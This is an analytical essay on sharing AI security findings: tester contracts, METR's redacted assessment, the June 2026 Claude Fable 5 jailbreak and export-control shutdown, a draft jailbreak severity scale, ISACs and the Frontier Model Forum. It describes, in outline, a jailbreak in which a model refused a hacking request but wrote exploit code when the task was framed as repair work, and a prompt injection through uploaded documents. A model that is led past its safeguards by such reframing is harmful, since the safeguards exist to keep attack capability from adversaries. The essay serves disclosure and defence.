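Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a large group of selected companies access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), the companies' agreements included confidentiality protections that they had requested because they feared attackers would target them. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened these terms, saying that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies,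 regulators, open-source maintainers and even the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now formally warn smaller banks about flaws in software they shared. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". That goes too far as a general rule, since a warning can expose a client that has not finished its repairs. But even though the partners had asked for secrecy to protect themselves, Anthropic was able to allow warnings once the program was running, though it would have been easier to write the exception at the start.

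### A clause for the bank

The bank and its testing firm could agree on something like this before the test:

> The firm may report a weakness in another company's product to that company or to a coordinator, ten working days after showing the client the report. The report must not contain the client's name or data, its agent's instructions or tool names, or anything else that would identify the client. The client may require the firm to remove such details and may delay the report once, by up to 30 days, to finish its own repairs. Publication needs separate consent.

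The clause lets the bank edit and delay a report but not veto it. The bank and the tester should agree on it before anyone knows what the test will find. Afterward, the bank has little reason to agree, because it bears the risk of exposure while other companies get most of the benefit. Before the test, the bank can see that it may one day depend on a warning from another bank's tester.

In the bank's case, the firm would write two reports, neither of which needs to reveal that a bank was involved. The developer would receive the model version, a description of the technique, the attack's success rate, and a working example built on the dummy agent. The library's maintainers would receive the affected version number and a description of the two bugs.

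Suppose the bank reads the drafts and notices that the dummy agent still uses the bank's own name for a type of account, so the firm changes it. The bank also uses its 30-day delay, because it hasn't yet stopped its agent from messaging unknown addresses. The reports then go out about 44 days after the bank first saw them. If CERT/CC takes the case and waits its usual 45 days, the library's other users get a public warning after roughly three months, which is a long time for a flaw that exposes customer accounts. A shorter delay, perhaps ten days, would be better if the bank can switch off the agent's messages while it works on a full repair.

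Removing the bank's name may not hide the bank from the developer, which hosts the model and may keep logs. The developer could search those logs for the text of the attack and find the bank's account. The firm should use new wording in the dummy attack and run it from its own account. If the firm advertises the bank as a customer, it can ask CERT/CC to withhold the firm's name as well.

The bank could also report the flaw itself. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward relevant reports to that developer or tell finders which model they use and where to report. Forwarding works well for a client that doesn't mind the developer knowing its name, and it avoids most ownership problems. The contract should then require the firm to help the developer reproduce the flaw, since the bank's staff may not be able to.

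### METR's redacted assessment

A tester can also agree to let the client remove information, as long as the tester may tell readers that the client did so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, works this way. It has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, and it publishes its principles for working with AI companies.

In late 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had to settle the same questions about publication as a red team would, although it wasn't looking for jailbreaks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use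 of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what it removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

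Anthropic's stated reason covers both a commercial interest and a safety interest, because keeping a research method from competitors protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow a race that many people consider dangerous. Readers can't tell how much each interest contributed to a particular cut. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing the removed material.

Readers can still judge how firm the main estimate was. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. One benchmark measure gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Readers can see how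 much the result depends on METR's choices, but they can't check what the interviews and internal data added.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could therefore correct a misleading impression despite Anthropic's right to redact, which counts in favor of the arrangement.

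In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Gleave, who argues for more openness from developers, is on its board.

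The bank's testing firm could adopt METR's two rights for its reports to the developer and the maintainers. In each report, the firm would say that it had removed details at a client's request and whether the recipient would need them to reproduce the flaw. A developer that tried the attack and failed would then know whether to run it again or ask the firm for more information.

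## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

A contract can specify whom a tester may tell about a flaw, but it can't determine how seriously the recipient should take it. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered it minor, but US officials considered it a threat to national security, and their response made the model unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. They had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted one afterward.

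### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. At the launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so a serious failure of Fable's safeguards could have given anyone access to those capabilities.

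Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release, while a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that it had not objected.

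Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to its models and takes part in Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing the new model and promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear whether they were testing on their own initiative. According to Fortune (2026), a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

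Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request, gives the most detailed public account of the finding in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

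On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they reported.

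Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter imposed export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

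### Who received the report

| Date | Recipient | Source | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently before the June 11 calls | Anthropic | Amazon | Notice of the jailbreak; Anthropic had read a report by the evening of June 12 |
| June 11 | White House officials, then Bessent | Jassy | A spoken account; according to Axios, Amazon also shared a report |
| June 12 | Anthropic | The government | A spoken account, then a letter without technical details |
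| By June 13 | Moussouris | Anthropic | The report |
| By June 15 | The public | Anthropic, then Moussouris | A general description, then the wording of the request |
| June 13 to 30 | Government reviewers | Anthropic, Amazon and other partners | The report and the evidence behind it |

Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had very little time to respond. CERT/CC normally gives a maker 45 days. Still, a company that believes it has found a danger to national security has good reason to tell the government sooner, and Amazon did so privately.

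The bigger problem was how little evidence the government gave Anthropic. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order. Because Amazon had already contacted it, Anthropic could examine the likely finding. If any of the other five companies had described a different problem, Anthropic could not have checked it.

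Accounts differ even on the report's origin. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic that calls it the White House's report, while Fortune attributes it to Amazon. The descriptions of its contents match, so they probably refer to the same document.

The argument over severity also made the exploit detail public. Moussouris quoted the successful request to show how harmless it was, and Fortune (2026) repeated it. Both models were offline at the time, which limited the risk, but publishing the wording would have been a serious mistake if the finding had been as dangerous as officials believed.

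### Why the government acted

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so much of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from reporters who saw the letter or spoke to officials.

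One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's argument that weaker models could produce the same results. A weak model that helps find a simple flaw may not be able to do much more, whereas a small gap in Fable's safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one. Amazon's test, as Moussouris describes it, could not rule out a larger gap because it used known and planted flaws. These can show that a request gets past the safeguards, but not how difficult a flaw the model would find in unfamiliar code.

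A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source believed the government would not have needed to act if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so the jailbreak may have prompted the order without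 being its main cause.

President Trump approved the decision soon after Jassy spoke with officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

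Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people normally use such models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Even if the order was lawful, the government had to decide whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify it.

### What the jailbreak added

Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

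Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, arguing that defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that a model that helps them do this is working as intended. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter against the controls on June 14. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious this finding was.

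Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned a small number of minor, previously known flaws. It omitted something important, the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things Fable's classifiers should stop, and explained that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable had therefore done something Anthropic meant to prevent, although the code gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. Defenders also write such code, because a script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack.

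Amazon has disclosed far less. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by security chief Amy Herzog, does not discuss the report. Herzog writes that the safeguards' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that Amazon's red team helped Anthropic improve them. Amazon did not say in either statement whether it thought its finding justified withdrawing the model.

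Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's support would matter because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But a judgment that the safeguards were strong overall does not establish how serious one way around them was.

### What the fix cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

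By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't cover every rewording of the technique. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders. After Fable's return, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders back.

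Anthropic soon relaxed the underlying rule on a newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes safeguards like Fable's, except that all users may have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block such searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to do. Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, so this did not directly contradict the government's position. In September, however, Anthropic applied the same policy to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the card includes. About three months after the order, a model this capable could openly do much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

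Because of the dispute, Anthropic lost 18 days of sales from its newest public model while it was preparing to list its shares. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for research, and participation in a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Some of these commitments build on earlier cooperation and may improve safety. Other developers also had reason to worry. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

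The episode may also discourage companies from reporting flaws, because a company that sells another developer's model now has to consider that a phone call about a flaw could take its own product off the market. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a counterpart to CVSS for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers jailbreaks that help with hacking, not those that help with biological weapons or other harms. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

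| Axis | Question for the grader | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
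| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

The grader scores capability gain first. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have, it scores zero and the grading ends. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational"), no matter how easily the technique works or how many people know about it.

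If there is some gain, the grader scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores. The total gives a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single result dangerous enough to require a response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The grader may also raise it if no fix is likely soon or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another unfixed one.

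Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps experts and not just beginners, and lower if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones. Ease of weaponization is scored as if the attacker already has the technique. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to use but extremely valuable to someone who can use it.

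### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in the widely used logging software Log4j. In its example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time, when no other tool or model could, would have provided a large capability gain. The same result today would provide no gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

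Suppose the finder in 2021 reports the jailbreak privately, and it works only on Log4Shell. It scores high on capability gain but zero on breadth and discoverability, so the total may look modest even though Log4Shell threatens a huge number of systems. The grader can correct this by raising the level because of the single dangerous result. In the present-day version, the grader stops at capability gain and leaves the jailbreak at CJS-0, even if the technique is widely available online.

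Two gradings of the same jailbreak can therefore differ without breaking the rule against lowering a score. That rule limits the grader's discretion after adding up the four axes, but it does not stop a later grader from starting again with a new baseline.

Amazon's finding exposes a weakness in the zero rule. A careful researcher tests a jailbreak on known or planted flaws, because looking for unknown ones could produce a real weapon. But if weaker models can find the same flaws, the measured capability gain is zero. Before closing the case, the developer should try the technique on harder targets in a controlled setting. Otherwise it may file a powerful jailbreak as informational because the finder chose safe examples.

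### How publication changes the score

Because discoverability counts toward the total, publishing a jailbreak can raise it a level even if the technique and the model stay the same. This doesn't apply to a jailbreak with no capability gain, because the grader stops before scoring discoverability.

This creates an awkward incentive to publicize jailbreaks, because a finder who stays quiet gets a lower rating, and perhaps a slower response, than one who posts the same jailbreak on social media.

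The discoverability axis is also ambiguous for simple jailbreaks. A technique that a trusted finder keeps secret scores zero, but one so easy to find that it "might as well be public" gets the full score. Before Moussouris's post, Amazon's technique arguably met both descriptions. Using the second seems safer, because someone else could try an ordinary repair request even if Amazon said nothing.

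### Who grades, and against what

The draft does not name an independent grader. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds to jailbreaks, including those reported through the public program it opened after the episode. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's general objection to developers grading themselves applies here. The rule against lowering a score offers limited protection, because a lenient developer can give a low score for capability gain at the start, and a score of zero ends the grading.

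The grader also has to decide which tools count as widely available. Anthropic's comparison in June included several of its own older models and a model from a Chinese competitor, and Anthropic reported that none of the comparison models had to be jailbroken. Including such models is reasonable because attackers can use them too, but one developer's weak safeguards can then lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. An old jailbreak can also fall to CJS-0 as models improve, even if nobody has fixed it. A published score should therefore include its date, the models in the comparison and whether the grader had to jailbreak them.

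Governments and developers may also want different baselines. A developer usually wants to know what one jailbreak adds to tools already on the market, while officials worried about a foreign intelligence service may care more about what an attacker could eventually get from the strongest model. A capability gain score of zero answers the developer's question but may not answer the officials'.

### Would the scale have changed the June decision?

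On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is a CJS-0. That score would probably not have changed the decision if Anthropic had assigned it. Anthropic's staff had already made the same argument to officials on June 12, when they said other models could do the same. The officials were not convinced, and they already had little trust in the company.

A score from CAISI might have been more persuasive, but CAISI would have needed time to run the report's examples through several other models, and the government's deadline was 90 minutes. The scale would have helped more if officials had also agreed in advance to keep a model available, perhaps with temporary restrictions, while CAISI checked a disputed finding.

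They could still have disputed the result. Moussouris argued that nobody could fix the behavior without harming defenders, and the draft lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a rating. It is unclear whether a grader can still raise the rating after a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring. Anthropic should settle this before the next dispute, because it determines whether a harmless but unfixable jailbreak can count as serious.

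The draft also says little about how to respond to each severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft does not propose a severity level at which a government should restrict a model, which was the question in June.

A shared scale could still have improved Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Jassy just reported a jailbreak in a model famous for its hacking skill. With a scale, he could have explained that the jailbreak worked on known and planted flaws, that nobody had yet compared it with other models, and that its severity was therefore provisional. Bessent would then have known to ask CAISI for that comparison.

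Herzog welcomed the draft as a "first structure" for judging and responding to such problems, but did not commit Amazon to using it. In the summary of its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", a term that matches the top of the scale. The summary gives no count of less serious jailbreaks. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

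## Closed exchanges: ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by six large AI developers. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about jailbreaks and other dangers confidentially among themselves. The agreement covers the kind of information Amazon found about Fable 5, but it is not publicly known whether the other four members heard about the finding through the Forum.

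The Frontier Model Forum runs a closed exchange, in which members share security information with each other but not with the public. Banks have had one since 1999, and most of what is known about how such exchanges succeed or fail comes from older industries such as banking.

### How an ISAC handles a report

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a group whose members share security information within an industry. In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries that run essential services to set up ISACs, and financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Hospitals, retailers and technology companies now have their own.

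Suppose the bank in the running example belongs to FS-ISAC. It could submit its finding through a secure website, under its own name or anonymously. An analyst at the center would check the report, remove details that could identify the bank, add anything the center knew about similar attacks, and send an alert to other members. The alert might describe hidden instructions in uploaded documents, name the affected version of the tool library, and recommend blocking messages to unknown addresses.

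Other banks could do more with this than with CERT/CC's jailbreak advisories, which gave deployers almost nothing to act on. Many of these banks run similar agents, and the analyst writes with them in mind. John Denning, FS-ISAC's security chief, told a 2026 conference panel that trust becomes valuable when members act on it (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Removing the bank's name protects it less inside an ISAC than elsewhere, because the readers know the industry. If only three banks have a support agent that reads uploads, other members can guess which bank it is.

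Anonymity can also discourage sharing. Denise Anderson, who leads the health sector's ISAC, told the same panel that banks in the early days of FS-ISAC were reluctant to attach their names to what they shared, and that this discouraged others. She said members shared more once they could see who was sharing. Letting members choose each time whether to be named, as FS-ISAC does, seems a sensible compromise, because anonymity may help a nervous member send its first report and names may encourage others to follow.

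The panelists worried that automation would fill their alerts with noise. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC warned that members would lose trust if quality fell, and that AI analysis could obscure where information came from. Findings about AI models are especially likely to be mistaken for false alarms, because a jailbreak that works one time in three will fail for many members who try it. An alert should therefore include the success rate and the model version.

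An ISAC also sends its warnings within one industry, but hospitals and shops may use the same tool library as the bank. The National Council of ISACs connects the centers, so a warning can reach other sectors, but the library's volunteer maintainers may not belong to any ISAC. The bank or its testing firm would still have to report the flaw to the maintainers and the model's developer.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

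ISACs mark their alerts with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that limit how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version, from 2022, has four colors, one of which also has a stricter form. The table matches each label to the part of a jailbreak report it suits best.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Suitable part of a jailbreak report |
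|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gives it | Harmful output, shown to a specialist who has to judge the severity |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | The exact prompt, for developers whose models it beats |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organization and among its clients who need it | Detection rules and affected versions |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The general class of technique and advice on testing for it |
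| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The flaw's existence and any fix |

Sharing a dangerous prompt under TLP:RED would often defeat the purpose of sending it, because the engineer who receives it is not allowed to show it to a colleague or add it to the company's training data. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the whole safeguards team can work on the prompt, but it must stay inside the company.

One jailbreak report may need three or four labels, so the sender should split it into separate documents. Otherwise the whole report takes the label of its most sensitive line, and deployers never get the detection rule. A recipient has to ask the source before sharing anything more widely than its label allows.

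Ordinary amber lets an organization share information with its clients, but the protocol defines "clients" as those who receive security services from the organization. A company that only buys access to an AI developer's model may not count. A developer that wants to warn its deployers should check with the source first.

TLP is a convention that depends on trust. It has no encryption rules and no penalties of its own, although an ISAC can write the labels into its membership terms. It limits whom a recipient may share information with, but not how the recipient may use it. A developer could use a rival's jailbreak report to plan a sales campaign without violating the label, as long as it did not share the report outside the company.

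### Why competitors hold back

Companies have several reasons not to share information. A report can embarrass the company that files it, give a customer grounds to sue, or help a competitor. Regular contact between rivals can also raise suspicions under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate on matters such as prices. Even without these risks, a company may prefer to leave the reporting to others.

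Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analyzed this last problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, a company that receives security information from others can reach the same level of protection for less money, so everyone can gain if everyone shares. But each company is tempted to take information without sharing its own.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two developers each want as much protection as $1 million of their own testing would buy. Sharing costs nothing, and if one developer shares its results, each dollar it spends on testing gives the other 50 cents' worth of protection.

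| | Developer A spends | Developer B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both share | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| Only B shares | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

If both share, each has to spend about $667,000, because half of what the other spends makes up the rest of the $1 million. If only B shares, B has to spend the full $1 million on its own testing, while A gets half of that for free and has to spend only $500,000. A saves most by not sharing, and B has no reason to keep sharing if it gets nothing back, so both can easily end up spending $1 million again. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that an exchange needs some incentive for members to contribute.

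Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model companies that share spend less on security. They also found that sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, and that its benefits grow with company size.

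Under the second model, large AI developers should gain a lot from an exchange because they sell similar products. However, both models assume that a company's security mainly protects its own business. A jailbreak mostly endangers people outside the company, so a developer has less reason to pay for prevention and less to gain from a rival's warning.

There is little measured evidence on participation, and some of it is discouraging. The US government's voluntary Automated Indicator Sharing program sends warning signs of attacks, such as malicious websites, directly between computers. Most of these warnings come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number shared fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and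 2022, after a major federal contributor stopped taking part. The drop shows how much an exchange can depend on a single participant, although it was measured in an automated feed, not in the conversations among an ISAC's members.

### What the 2015 act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove some of the legal risks that discouraged companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies that follow the act's rules are protected from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over sharing this information with each other or with the government. People can't use freedom-of-information requests to obtain what companies share with the government, and according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, regulators can't use it against the company that shared it.

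In return, companies have to remove personal information. The bank's testing firm would need to delete customers' names from its evidence, but could leave the bank's name in. The act also leaves private contracts in force, so a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement still needs the client's permission, or a clause like the one suggested earlier for the bank.

The act covers prompt injection much more clearly than jailbreaks. It defines a cybersecurity threat by the harm to an information system or its data, much as the CVE Program defines a vulnerability. A prompt injection that makes an agent send account records to a stranger clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that yields weapon instructions may not, because the harm is not to the system or its data, which is also why such jailbreaks fit badly in the CVE catalog. A developer that shares one with a competitor may therefore not have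 the act's protection.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer problems, such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. His comments appear in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

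The act's future is also uncertain. It expired after ten years, and its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal was retroactive to September 30, 2025 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), but companies deciding whether to share information during the first lapse could not have relied on that. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date from the end of September to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

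In early December 2026 that date was days away. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it comes with limits on how officials may press social media companies to restrict speech. His objection has little to do with sharing threat information, which both parties support.

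The lapses seem to have done less damage than the act's supporters feared. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. An AI company or small testing firm that has never joined an exchange lacks the contracts, lawyers and habits that established exchanges have. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools (Bureaucracy Times).

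### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum was launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the Forum's members at the time signed the sharing agreement, which it made public on March 28, 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

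- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate advanced models, and the people behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own

The first category is broader than what the CVE catalog accepts, because it covers jailbreaks without requiring harm to data or systems. Members also don't have to agree on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability before discussing it, so DeepSeek's dispute with CERT/CC over Inception would not have kept the finding out of this exchange.

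Unlike TLP, the agreement limits how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, members may improve their defenses against known attacks, design tests, or generate artificial training data to close a known gap. The last of these would cover the method Peng and colleagues tested, which trains a filter from a single real jailbreak. The Forum also says its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so members do not depend entirely on the 2015 act.

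A group of six can deal with free riders better than a large ISAC can, because each member can see fairly easily whether another ever contributes and can hold back its own findings in response.

On June 4, 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, still asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Eight days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, which presumably made the other members' lawyers more cautious about export rules.

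### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer and helped the Forum develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber requests that could have either harmless or dangerous uses (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*). In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

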